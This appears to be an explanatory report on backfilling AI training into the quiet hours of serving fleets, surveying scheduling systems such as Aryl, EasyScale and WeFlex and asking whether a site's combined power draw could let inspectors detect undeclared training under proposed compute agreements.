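# Running AI training in the quiet hours of serving fleets, and whether the combined power load hides it

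## What is backfilling, and what would a verifier need to find?

Backfilling means running training or batch jobs on computers bought to answer users' requests, during the hours when few requests arrive. Companies that offer AI models own enough hardware for their busiest hour, and it is too expensive to leave idle for the rest of the day. Backfilling also matters for AI oversight, because researchers have proposed agreements between governments that would limit large training runs but not everyday use of AI models. An inspector under such an agreement might have little more to go on than a power meter at the edge of the site, and a site that answers users by day and trains at night draws a great deal of power around the clock.

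*Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a week of use in one such fleet, a group of about 4,000 graphics processors at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Traffic peaked for about four hours each night, when users' requests occupied close to 95% of the processors. It then fell to its lowest point before dawn, at less than half of the peak.

Li and colleagues designed a scheduling system that uses those quiet hours for training. One scheduler handles user traffic, estimates how many servers it will need, and lends out the rest as whole servers. A second scheduler starts training jobs on them. When traffic builds again, the first scheduler specifies how many servers it needs back, and the second chooses which ones to vacate to interrupt as few jobs as possible. Interrupted jobs resume later from their saved progress, or start over if they have none. Li and colleagues tested this on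 64 processors and in simulations of a much larger fleet. The Chinese developer DeepSeek does something similar with its live service. By its own account, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, it answers users on all its servers at the daytime peak and moves some servers to research and training at night.

### Serving, training and the spare hours

Serving, also called inference, is running a finished model to answer users' requests. Training is the long computation beforehand that sets the model's numerical weights by adjusting them a little at a time over a very large body of data. Both run on accelerators, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and people often count them in units of Nvidia's H100.

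The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. An H100 can execute about 10^15 of them per second. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) used that figure to convert known runs into machine time. It put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 days on one H100 at its peak rate. Real training falls well short of the peak. At 35% of it, the same run would take about 10,400 days (28 years) on one H100, or about a day on 10,000 of them.

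Large training runs use thousands of accelerators at once, and most of these runs are synchronous. In each step, every accelerator processes its share of the data, then they all exchange results and update the model. None starts the next step until the slowest has finished. The run's cadence is the rate at which these steps repeat, often about one per second. Serving has no common step, because separate groups of accelerators handle different users' requests as they arrive.

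Users won't wait for answers, so an operator must own enough accelerators to meet evening demand, and some of them sit idle at quieter hours. Training jobs can wait, and often do. At ByteDance, they queued for more than 3,000 seconds on average while serving machines stood idle. The trough is the part of the day when serving uses the fewest accelerators. Backfilling is lending the idle accelerators to training jobs during the trough, and reclaiming is taking them back to serve users.

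GPUs in a serving fleet can sit idle at any hour, not only at night. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at the Chinese company Ant Group where each online service holds enough GPUs for its own peak, so those assigned to less popular models go unused between bursts of requests. The paper's system uses this idle time for customers' batch requests, which can wait for minutes or hours, and for sample generation in reinforcement learning, where a model still in training produces answers that a trainer then uses to improve it. The GPUs generating these answers do the same kind of work as in serving, but the work is part of a training run. An agreement that counts training FLOP would have to specify whether to include these operations.

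Occupancy, which Li and colleagues measured, is the share of accelerators that an operator has assigned to serving at a given moment. It is easy to confuse with hardware utilisation, which is the share of their peak arithmetic rate that the chips achieve, and which is usually far lower. A fleet at 95% occupancy has almost no accelerators free for training, even though its chips may spend much of each second waiting for data.

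Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100-class accelerators. Serving uses 95% of them at the evening peak, 43% at the trough before dawn and 65% on average, and the operator always keeps 5% in reserve. That leaves none for training at the peak and 52,000 at the trough. Each accelerator draws 1.0 kW when training and 0.3 kW when idle, including its share of cooling and other overhead.

### The verification problem

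In Shavit's early formulation of the problem, a Verifier wants to know whether a Prover keeps to agreed rules on training. The Verifier may be a regulator or a foreign government, and the Prover is whoever runs the chips. Shavit assumes that the Prover might gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The rules could concern a run's data or the abilities of the finished model, but the paper's calculations use a threshold of total FLOP. A developer might have to report runs above the threshold, seek approval for them or avoid them altogether. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) likewise includes runs above a FLOP threshold and unlicensed runs among the breaches that a verifier would need to detect.

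International agreements of this sort remain proposals. Some domestic rules have also used compute thresholds. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a US executive order that temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For the voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists milestones that include internal controls, board committees and external auditors, but no limit on training runs.

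Because serving stays permitted, a verifier has to establish what the accelerators are doing, not just how many there are or whether they are switched on. Shavit proposed firmware that occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in a chip's memory for inspectors to check later. This runs into the same problem, because Shavit saw no straightforward way to determine whether a chip was training a neural network, and so should record its weights, or running an unrelated job exempt from oversight. The scheme also requires chips with suitable security features and an owner who lets inspectors examine them. Measurements from outside the machines would require much less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the term workload classification for telling AI development from deployment by high-level measurements such as power draw. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to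 Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought this would probably be difficult against a state that wanted to cheat, but more feasible if inspectors could see the operator's code for a while and so learn what its honest workloads look like.

Any such test can miss a training run or indicate training when there is none. Its false-alarm rate is how often it makes the second error. A verifier that tests a site once a day with a false-alarm rate of 1% should expect three or four false accusations a year, which is a lot for an agreement between governments that already distrust each other.

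### Three cases that call for different evidence

What the verifier must find depends on what work the operator has said its hardware runs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) calls this statement the declaration.

If an operator openly declares its backfilling, signs of training at night prove nothing further, and the only possible dispute is whether the night's jobs belong to a run above the size threshold. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that suits this case, called compute accounting. The site keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check entries (in part by rerunning some of the declared work), and the site then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Power readings could help check the register but could hardly replace it.

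Undeclared training in a fleet declared as serving only is a clearer case, because training of any size contradicts the declaration. As Kimpson states the task, the verifier does not trust the declaration and must check that the hardware runs nothing else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) distinguishes a concealing operator, which reshapes its workload to avoid detection, from a benign one, which trains without regard to the meter. If a company's engineers began filling the trough with training jobs and the company never updated its declaration, it would be a benign operator but still in breach.

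The remaining case is a large run among smaller training jobs that the agreement permits. The verifier can conclude nothing from the presence of training and not much from the amount, since fifty small runs may use as many FLOP as one large one. It has to show that a good part of the work belongs to a single run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates a somewhat similar data centre, in which one workload, either training or serving, takes 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (short further training of existing models) share the rest. The small jobs run whether or not the dominant workload is training, so a test must distinguish the large run from them. Backfilling would make this harder than it is in the simulation, because much of the site keeps serving during a night run. In the example fleet, 43,000 accelerators are still serving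 in the quietest hour.

In the two cases where some training is allowed, a threshold on total FLOP makes the verifier's job harder, because a meter measures a site's current power draw while the threshold applies to a sum over weeks or months. A run can stop when users return in the morning and continue from its saved state the next night, so the verifier would have to link work done on different nights. It may also have to link work done at different sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together, and a meter at any one of them would measure only that site's part.

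### What a facility meter reads

A facility meter sits on the feed of the whole site, outside the operator's control, and repeatedly measures the site's total power draw. The verifier gets what Kimpson and his co-authors call "one scalar time series" in the detection paper, which combines accelerators, network equipment and cooling with no breakdown by machine or job. The level of the power draw is not much help. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the continuous draw of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, and cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, probably an undercount. A verifier who already knows that a site holds accelerators has to look at how the power draw changes.

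Backfilling matters to verification mainly because it makes steady power use around the clock weak evidence of hidden training. A fleet that only answered users should draw the most power when they are awake and the least before dawn, but a high night load is now ordinary for a site that backfills. In the example fleet, the 52,000 free accelerators draw 15.6 MW if they idle through the trough and 52 MW if they train. An honest operator that runs declared training jobs at night therefore raises its night load by about 36 MW, simply to get more use out of its machines. An operator that trained nothing could fill much of the same dip with batch requests of the kind that Shi and colleagues describe.

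Adding up a month of readings gives an energy total. Every operation uses some energy, so the total sets a limit on how much work the site can have done. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting it into an approximate number of FLOP, but concede that such a coarse measure may catch only large violations. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues explain that the conversion is imprecise because the energy an operation uses depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where they sit in memory and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these and an outside meter measures none of them, so very different amounts of work can produce the same reading. The total also doesn't distinguish the operations that trained a model from those that served one.

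The second-by-second rhythm is the signal most closely tied to training itself. In a synchronous run, the accelerators all draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange results, so the power of the whole site can swing about once a second. Serving systems add and drop requests at every step, so their demand fluctuates without a steady beat. A meter has to take about two readings a second to show the difference, which one-minute averages would hide. Kimpson and colleagues could find the beat in simulated facility power, but nobody has yet repeated their test on the measured power of a large site. The method detects a regular schedule, so other equipment that cycles at a similar rate can also trigger it.

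## How much serving capacity falls idle, and when?

How much training an operator can do at night depends first on how far user demand falls. The example fleet has the same occupancy as the ByteDance cluster, which Li and colleagues recorded every five minutes in the first week of October 2020. They counted a GPU as occupied if it was running at least one serving job. Serving occupied about 65% of the cluster on average, and used about 2.2 times as many GPUs in the busiest part of the day as in the quietest.

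Those figures date from two years before ChatGPT. The week also fell in China's National Day holiday, when people may well use their phones at different hours. ByteDance's idle GPUs were much less useful for training than the example fleet's would be, because the company served users mainly on Nvidia's T4, a far weaker chip than the V100s in its training cluster. At most 21% of its training jobs could run on whatever type of GPU was free, and the rest specified a particular type.

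### DeepSeek's spare nodes

DeepSeek serves its models on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and uses the same number formats as in training. Its idle servers can therefore go straight to research and training at night. The company's own account, which Atlas Cloud and *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduce, covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Its two main models, V3 and R1, together occupied 278 nodes (servers with eight GPUs each) at the peak and 226.75 on average. That is 2,224 GPUs at the peak and 1,814 on average, a difference of 410 GPUs, or 51.25 nodes.

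The account also puts the day's cost at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU per hour. Renting 1,814 GPUs for 24 hours at that rate would cost exactly that much, so the figures are at least consistent.

DeepSeek's average was 82% of its peak, against 68% at ByteDance, which suggests a shallower trough. But DeepSeek's account covers only one Thursday and Friday and gives no node count for the quietest hour. An average of 410 spare GPUs could mean 410 free all day, or about 1,230 free for eight hours and none at other times. The second pattern would be much more useful for a large training run. The 410 figure also leaves out any servers that DeepSeek held in reserve above the day's peak.

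### Daily demand for language models

Most newer evidence comes from traces, which are logs of when requests arrived and how large they were. They usually measure demand in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *DynamoLLM* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of requests to two services at Microsoft Azure. The load on the conversation service peaked at 1.7 times its average and 3.3 times its lowest level. The load on the coding service varied much more, peaking at 2.8 times its average and 34.6 times its lowest level. It fell every night and was much lower at weekends, so people evidently used the service at work. Azure's peak-to-lowest ratios cover a whole week, while ByteDance's compares hours of the same day, so part of the gap between them comes from the weekend.

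A fall in tokens doesn't free a proportional number of accelerators, because an operator first has to move the remaining requests onto fewer machines and normally keeps a minimum number of copies of each model running in case one fails. The last column below doesn't account for these limits. It applies each service's ratio of average to peak to the example fleet, which peaks at 95,000 accelerators, so the figures for the two Azure services are upper estimates.

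| Source | What it counts | Peak ÷ lowest | Average as share of peak | Average spare in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ByteDance, 2020 | Occupied GPUs | 2.2 | 68% | 30,000 |
| Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek, 2025 | Occupied nodes | Not given | 82% | 17,500 |
| Stojkovic and colleagues, conversation | Tokens per second | 3.3 | 59% | 39,000 |
| Stojkovic and colleagues, coding | Tokens per second | 34.6 | 36% | 61,000 |

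DeepSeek's figure is probably the best guide to a large developer's idle capacity today, because DeepSeek is itself a large developer and the figure is a count of machines. Based on that figure, the example fleet, with 30,000 spare accelerators on average, somewhat overstates the capacity an operator would have for training at night.

*Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), another Microsoft study, describes how the company leases idle copies of its models to outside customers at a lower price, on condition that it can take them back. At times these leases may cover 25% of the copies in a region, which gives a rough idea of how much capacity a cloud company can spare in practice.

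Two larger traces from 2025 and 2026 confirm the daily cycle, although neither study states a peak-to-trough ratio. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to Chutes, a platform that hosts open models, between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening UTC, especially on weekdays, and fell overnight and at weekends. This pattern lasted all year, but the number of daily requests varied widely, rising to a peak in late summer and autumn and then declining into early 2026. An operator with enough hardware for the autumn peak would have had spare accelerators at every hour by the spring.

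In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) sampled requests that the routing service AI Ping sent to Chinese providers in the last quarter of 2025. Demand was lowest between about 6 and 8 a.m. Beijing time and highest between 3 and 4 p.m., with a lower plateau in the evening. ByteDance's peak in 2020 came at night, when people had time for entertainment. A language-model fleet with many business customers may instead be busiest in the afternoon, so its long quiet period would start earlier.

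Operators can predict when serving load will fall. *WarmServe* (2025) tests a simple forecast based on the load at the same time on previous days and on the most recent readings. Across traces from Azure and elsewhere, the forecast predicted a model's peak load with an average accuracy of 92.7% and its average load with 94.7%. With a forecast this accurate, an operator could have training jobs ready before the servers become free.

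### What makes the trough shallower

Users in different time zones are active at different hours, so a worldwide service can have a much flatter load than a national one. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured this using part of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Within single regions, the highest load of the day was between 2.88 and 32.64 times the lowest. For five regions combined, it was only 1.29 times the lowest. If the example fleet could pool its users this well, 74% of its accelerators would still be serving in the quietest hour, leaving only about 21,000 free for training instead of 52,000.

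Few real services have users spread evenly across five regions. Chutes still had a clear daily cycle, and about 89% of the requests in the AI Ping sample came from within China. The five-region result is better read as an upper limit on how much time zones can help.

Software agents could also flatten the curve, because they can keep sending requests while their users sleep. Nixon and colleagues found that the typical time between a user's requests shortened towards early 2026, and suggest that greater use of agents may be part of the reason. Chutes' records do not identify agents, however, so they can't be used to measure how much of the night's traffic was automated. Automation could also deepen the trough, because a company that starts its agents when staff arrive adds to the daytime peak. In the AI Ping sample, weekday demand was concentrated in particular hours, which Li, He and colleagues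 attribute partly to batch jobs and automated workflows.

Operators can delay batch requests more easily than interactive ones. A customer who wants summaries of a large document archive may not mind whether they arrive in an hour or the next morning, so the operator can offer a lower price and process the request when demand is low. In the Microsoft workloads, Jaiswal and colleagues found that interactive requests rose and fell each day, while batch requests, which had deadlines of up to about 24 hours, arrived at a steady rate all week. An operator that held batch requests until night could fill part of the nightly trough in interactive demand, but would then have fewer accelerators left for training.

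Off-peak pricing encourages customers to fill idle capacity themselves. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered discounts at night (Analytics Vidhya, *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, 2025). It also moved servers to training at night, so discounted requests and training competed for the same hours. An operator would presumably choose between them by comparing the discounted revenue with the value of the extra training.

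Scarcity of accelerators should have a similar effect. In January 2026, Amazon raised its price for reserved blocks of H200s, a successor to the H100, by 15%, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. An operator that can't buy enough chips for its busiest hour has to make some users wait or give them less. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications* (2026) lists ways providers might give users less, such as shortening prompts or sending requests to compressed versions of a model. Delaying or reducing service in these ways lowers the number of accelerators needed for serving at the peak, which brings the peak closer to the trough. Scarcity also makes an idle accelerator more expensive, so the operator has a stronger reason to backfill whatever trough remains.

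### What deepens it

Most operators buy or reserve accelerators close to their users and give each region enough for its own peak, rather than pooling regions as fully as Xia and colleagues propose. Renting by the hour would avoid the idle time, but it costs much more. Xia and colleagues give Amazon's price for a server with eight H100s as $37.56 an hour on a three-year reservation and $98.32 on demand. They calculate that reserving for the combined peak of all regions would cost 40.5% less than reserving for each region's peak separately.

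Distance makes pooling harder, because sending a request to another region can add up to 200 milliseconds before the answer begins. That was too long for older services such as web search, which often process a request in tens of milliseconds. It matters less for a language model that takes several seconds to write its answer, although users do notice a delay before the first word. Rules about where personal data may go also limit pooling, which is why Jaiswal and colleagues model only the U.S. regions of Microsoft's service. A regional fleet therefore tends to have a deep trough, and its quiet hours fall at the same time every night.

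Operators also need accelerators in reserve for sudden spikes, because preparing more servers takes too long to help with a spike already under way. In the Microsoft system, loading a model onto new servers takes about 10 minutes if a copy is stored in the same region, and about two hours if it has to come from another. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports from the Chinese company Tencent that operators keep enough GPUs for their peaks because requests arrive in bursts and customer contracts limit waiting times. This leaves capacity idle at most hours of the day.

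Promises about response times make operators hold more idle hardware, but they also limit how much of it a borrower can use. Shi and colleagues measured idle time on 1,100 Ant Group GPUs that ran rarely used models. They replayed a week of requests and assumed that a service would release its GPUs after 60 seconds without a request. Under this rule, the GPUs were free 47.8% of the time. Half of the gaps lasted about a minute or less, but 59% of the free time fell in gaps of more than an hour, which would suit longer jobs.

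The share of that time Ant could lend depended on how fast a service could resume. If a sleeping model could resume in five seconds, the company could lend about 38% of all GPU time and still meet a loose target for response times. If the model had to be reloaded from disk, which took about 240 seconds, Ant could lend less than 8%, even with a waiting period tuned for each service. Shi and colleagues call their estimates upper bounds because they assume that a borrower always has work ready and that every GPU in a service falls idle together. They also found about 3,000 more GPUs whose services received no user requests. Ant kept these services running for later tests and in case it had to return to an older model.

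### Idle accelerators and idle arithmetic

Published figures for "GPU utilisation" can differ severalfold for the same fleet because people use the term for different things. ByteDance used it to mean occupancy, while Stojkovic and colleagues use it to mean the share of time a GPU is running any program. Hardware utilisation, unlike either of these, measures the arithmetic the chips do.

A test of DeepSeek's model by the research group LMSYS makes the difference concrete. As LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes, the model ran on twelve nodes with eight H100s each. Some nodes read the users' prompts and others wrote the answers, at 22,300 tokens per second per node. Large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, need several nodes to be served effectively, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference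 Theoretical Model* (2025) explains. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Each weight in use takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A node that writes answers therefore executes:

22,300 × 37 × 10^9 × 2 ≈ 1.65 × 10^15 FLOP per second

Its eight GPUs could execute 8 × 10^15 operations per second at their peak, so hardware utilisation is about 21%, while occupancy is 100%. If every serving accelerator in the example fleet worked at this rate during the evening peak, the fleet would do only about 20% of the arithmetic it could, yet none of its accelerators would be free for training.

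The missing 79% is mostly time that the chip spends waiting for data. To write each token, it has to fetch weights and earlier results from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. An operator can't give this time to other jobs as it could with an idle server, but it can use some of the longer pauses between requests. Liu and colleagues did this at Tencent, where their system ran batch requests on GPUs that were still assigned to users and paused the batch work within a millisecond when a user's request arrived. Across 8,054 GPUs, average utilisation rose by 34.6%, which they equate to saving 2,170 GPUs. The batch requests were to finished models, and such requests are much easier to interrupt than a synchronous training run across thousands of chips.

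GPU use in surveys of ordinary companies is sometimes far lower than in any of these fleets. Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud costs, measured tens of thousands of server clusters that companies rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Average GPU utilisation was 5%, according to TechRadar. One organisation reached 49% on its H200s and 30% on its H100s. Many of the others had apparently ordered more GPUs than they needed because delivery times were long and they saw running out as the greater risk.

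A frontier developer is unlikely to have 95% of its fleet free for training. An ordinary company may run a few models with occasional users, and each model needs its own GPUs even when nobody is using it. *C2CServe* (2026) analyses a three-week trace from Alibaba in which the median active model was likewise idle for 96% of the hours observed. The models were busy at different times, however, so their combined demand was much smoother. A frontier developer has millions of users on a small number of models, and its engineers can move servers between those models and to training. At DeepSeek, for example, the average number of nodes in use for serving was 82% of the daily peak.

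## How do operators run training on capacity they may have to give back?

An operator that lends serving accelerators to training must reclaim them before users notice a delay, preferably without losing hours of training work. Researchers at ByteDance and two universities in Hong Kong designed Aryl to do both. *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a revised version published under a new name, gives more detail on forecasting and reports slightly lower results.

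### One lending cycle

The cycle starts when a small neural network predicts how many GPUs serving will need over the next five minutes. The serving scheduler alone decides how many servers to lend or take back. It never lends the last 2% of the serving cluster, because the median burst of traffic within five minutes was about 2% of the cluster's capacity. About half of all bursts were therefore larger, and for those the operator depends on a good forecast or the quick return of lent servers. The example fleet's 5% reserve is more cautious.

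Each scheduler keeps a list of the servers it may use, and a coordinating program lends a server by adding it to the training scheduler's list, without moving any hardware. The program removes the server from that list once no training job is running on it. Because each loan is a whole server, training and serving never share a machine at the same time. The system lends only within one data centre, where the network between servers is fast enough for training.

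To fill the new servers, the training scheduler splits each job's GPU demand into a base demand, which is the minimum the job can run on, and a flexible demand, which is the extra GPUs that would speed it up. It first starts as many jobs as it can at their base demand, beginning with the shortest. It then gives any leftover GPUs to the elastic jobs that would save the most time with them.

The scheduler places fixed-size jobs on the permanent training servers where possible, and elastic jobs on the lent ones. It keeps base and flexible demand on separate groups of lent servers. ByteDance's serving GPUs have less memory than its training GPUs, so a job that moves to them processes fewer examples per GPU in each step. The scheduler gives the job more GPUs to keep the total per step the same.

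When users return, the training scheduler first gives back machines that hold only flexible demand, meaning GPUs that jobs can lose and still keep running, though more slowly. In simulation, this step supplied an average of 53.5% of the servers requested. If more are needed, the scheduler has to stop jobs. A synchronous job of fixed size stops on all its servers if it loses one.

### Choosing which jobs to stop

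The number of interrupted jobs depends on which servers the scheduler returns. Li and colleagues illustrate this with six lent servers, two of which must be returned. Each of the last three columns gives a possible measure of the disruption caused by returning each server.

| Server | Jobs on it | Number of jobs | Sum of the jobs' GPU shares | Sum of the jobs' server shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
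| 1 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | C and D | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 6 | D | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The best choice is to return servers 1 and 2, which both run job A, so only one job stops. A scheduler that counted the jobs on each server could miss this, because five of the six servers have one job each. It might return servers 3 and 4 and stop two jobs. Counting GPU shares is worse, because server 5 then looks least disruptive. It holds only 20% of job C's GPUs and 20% of job D's, but returning it stops both jobs.

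Aryl uses the last column. For each job on a server, it divides 1 by the number of servers the job runs on, then adds up the results. Job A runs on two servers, so each has a total of 0.5. Server 5 runs two jobs, each spread over two servers, so its total is 1. The scheduler returns the server with the lowest total, removes the stopped jobs from their other servers, recalculates the totals and repeats. Returning server 1 stops job A, which leaves server 2 empty with a total of 0, so server 2 goes back next.

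Servers 4 and 6 also have a cost of 0.5 at the start, so the method can start with the wrong server. A shortcut is still necessary, because an exhaustive search for the best answer took 7 to 21 minutes, longer than the five minutes between decisions. The method takes one to three milliseconds, and the search took about 420,000 times as long. The method interrupted no more jobs than the best answer when the request was for fewer than 60 servers, and 19% more when the request was larger.

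The example fleet would often be above that point. It has 52,000 free accelerators at the trough, or 6,500 servers of eight, and needs all of them back by the evening peak. If demand rose steadily over six hours, the operator would have to reclaim about 90 servers every five minutes. An operator running many small jobs could choose which ones to stop, but each return would affect a single run spread over every lent server, so that run would have to be elastic.

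### What lending gained

To estimate the benefit for a large fleet, Li and colleagues replayed 15 days of ByteDance's records in a simulator. The records covered 50,390 training jobs on 3,544 training GPUs, and the simulated training cluster could borrow from 4,160 serving GPUs. These are the revised results:

| Arrangement | Average wait to start | Average completion time | GPUs in use, both clusters | Interruptions per 100 jobs |
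|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lending | 3,072 s | 16,610 s | 52% | 0 |
| Lending, servers returned at random | 2,901 s | 14,678 s | 64% | 20.9 |
| Lending, servers chosen by cost | 2,212 s | 12,947 s | 65% | 14.9 |
| The same, with elastic jobs | 2,010 s | 11,236 s | 65% | 12.2 |

With lending and elastic jobs together, the average wait fell by a factor of 1.53 and the average completion time by a factor of 1.48. The 2022 version reported the same factor for the wait but 1.50 for completion time. It also reported a relative increase of 26.9% in GPU use, which the revision lowered to 25% (from 52% to 65% of all GPUs).

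Lending shortened the longest waits most. The 95th-percentile wait fell from 8,357 seconds to 3,358, while half of all jobs waited less than a minute even without lending. Lending lets jobs start sooner but doesn't make them run faster, so the rest of the improvement came from elastic jobs. About 5% of the jobs were elastic, but they were large and used 36% of the training cluster's resources.

Interruptions averaged 12.2 per 100 jobs, or about 410 a day. That is a lot, though the simulation assumed that no interrupted job had saved its progress. It also assumed that an elastic job speeds up in exact proportion to its number of GPUs. When each added worker contributed 20% less, the average completion time rose by about 6%.

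The test on real machines gave smaller gains. It used 32 training GPUs and 32 serving GPUs, with 180 jobs submitted over eight hours. Waiting times fell by a factor of 1.38 on average and completion times by 1.22. The serving side never lent more than three servers at once, which together had about as much computing power as one training server. The test shows the mechanism works, but gives little evidence of how much a large fleet would gain. Li and colleagues call the prototype ready for deployment, but report no results from production.

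### Saving progress

A training job can survive an interruption if it has a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights and everything else needed to continue. When the job restarts, it loads its latest checkpoint and repeats only the steps since then. A job that saves every hour loses half an hour of work on average if it stops without warning. An operator that can forecast the morning rise in demand can warn the job early enough for it to save again, so it loses almost nothing.

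Many of ByteDance's jobs had no checkpoints. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the average completion time fell by a further factor of 1.24 when 80% of jobs saved checkpoints. On the test machines, it took 63 seconds on average to save a checkpoint, stop the job, restart it on other servers and load the checkpoint.

Restarting a large production job can take much longer. *Resilience-Aware Elastic Scaling for Cloud-Native Online DL Training on Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports delays of 10 to more than 40 minutes at Tencent. Checkpoints there are often tens to hundreds of gigabytes, and each server has to download one along with its software. At an assumed 1 gigabyte per second, a 200-gigabyte checkpoint takes more than three minutes to download. A server that still has a copy on its disk can skip the download.

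The machines also have to start in the right order. Some training software needs the coordinating machine to start first, and some needs it to wait until all the others are ready. Wu and colleagues tested four common frameworks on Tencent's platform. With three of them, more than 90% of attempts failed when the platform sent start commands without checking the order, while every attempt succeeded when it checked first.

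### Keeping the result the same

Changing the number of GPUs used for training can change the resulting model. Each GPU usually processes a fixed number of examples per step, so halving the GPUs halves the number of examples used for each weight update. Engineers can compensate by adjusting other settings, but only approximately.

In *EasyScale*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested two existing elastic systems by training a small image classifier on different numbers of GPUs. Final overall accuracy varied by 0.6% with one system and 2.8% with the other. Accuracy on single classes of image varied by up to 7.4% and 17.3% respectively. They believed this uncertainty was the main reason companies rarely used elastic training.

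Their own system, EasyScale, fixes the number of workers at the start and lets them share whatever GPUs are available. Suppose a run has four workers on four GPUs and then loses two GPUs. Each remaining GPU now runs two workers in turn:

1. The first worker processes its usual share of the examples and calculates how the weights should change.
2. EasyScale moves that result to the server's main memory, and the second worker takes over the GPU.
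3. When all four workers have finished, the system combines their results and updates the model once.

The step takes about twice as long, but it uses the same examples and settings as before. The workers on each GPU share one copy of the model, so adding workers needs hardly any extra memory.

EasyScale is designed to produce a model that is identical to the last bit. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. EasyScale therefore saves the order in which it combines the workers' results. It also saves the state of the random-number generators and prevents the software from switching between routines for the same calculation.

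In EasyScale's tests on eight models, a run that went from four GPUs to two had exactly the same training error at every step as one that stayed on four. Switching to a different type of GPU was harder. Four of the models relied on routines tuned to particular chips, and avoiding those routines added an average performance overhead of 236%, so EasyScale keeps such models on one type of GPU.

Exact repetition could also help inspectors who rerun declared work for compute accounting, because a system like this could let them use fewer GPUs. But EasyScale covers only training in which each worker has a full copy of the model. Large language models are usually too big for one GPU, so developers split them across several. Li, Xiao and colleagues left that kind of training to future work.

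EasyScale has run in production at a company the paper does not name. One cluster there had more than 3,000 GPUs, which the company had previously reserved for serving and engineers' development work. The paper compares one day before deployment with one day after, in late 2021. The share of GPUs assigned to a job rose by 17.1%, and the average activity of the GPUs' processing units rose by 62.1%.

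On the second day, training jobs used an average of 459 GPUs that would otherwise have been idle, at most about 15% of the cluster. Higher-priority work took GPUs back 362 times. The training jobs released them within seconds, filled them again within five minutes after the other work left, and never failed. Demand may have differed between the two days, so the percentages are rough. The quick release and lack of failures are stronger evidence because they don't depend on comparing the two days.

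The same company's records show why large jobs especially need to be elastic. Over two days on one of its GPU clusters, jobs that requested more than eight GPUs made up 61.7% of the failures caused by the company taking GPUs back, while single-GPU jobs made up 5.3%.

### Night lending at Tencent

WeFlex, which Wu and colleagues built for Tencent's messaging service WeChat, has the longest production record. By 2025 it had been in use for more than a year, on clusters with over 10,000 GPUs, including H20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Those borrowing GPUs include teams that train and fine-tune large language models.

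Between about midnight and 6 a.m., WeFlex lends out spare GPUs that WeChat otherwise uses for training rather than serving. WeChat continuously retrains the models that recommend videos and news, using a stream of data about what people are watching. That stream shrinks when users go to sleep, so the training needs fewer GPUs. On 1,000 GPUs over two days in March 2025, average utilisation ranged from 39% in the quietest hours to 92% at the peak, a daily pattern much like that of serving.

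On average, other teams received only about 40% of the GPUs they asked for, but this rose to around 65% during the lending hours. Utilisation across the whole cluster rose by about 10%.

Under WeFlex, a low-priority borrower gets 30 to 60 seconds' notice to save what it can before stopping. That is little time for a large model unless all its servers can save their parts at once. The lender is entitled to get back the same GPUs or others of equal quality. Only 58% of the GPUs were available without interruption for a full month, and owners of the reliable ones didn't want worse ones in return. WeFlex therefore labels each lent GPU with its owner and keeps several dozen servers idle to replace any that fail while on loan.

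Getting the same machines back also avoids most of the downloading, because they still have the lender's software and latest checkpoint on disk. WeFlex stores incoming data during the remaining pause and processes it afterwards. In a test on part of WeChat's video service, this reduced interruptions from around 30 minutes to tens of seconds. The rate at which users clicked on recommendations fell by 7.5% with ordinary restarts and did not change with WeFlex.

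### Systems built for language models

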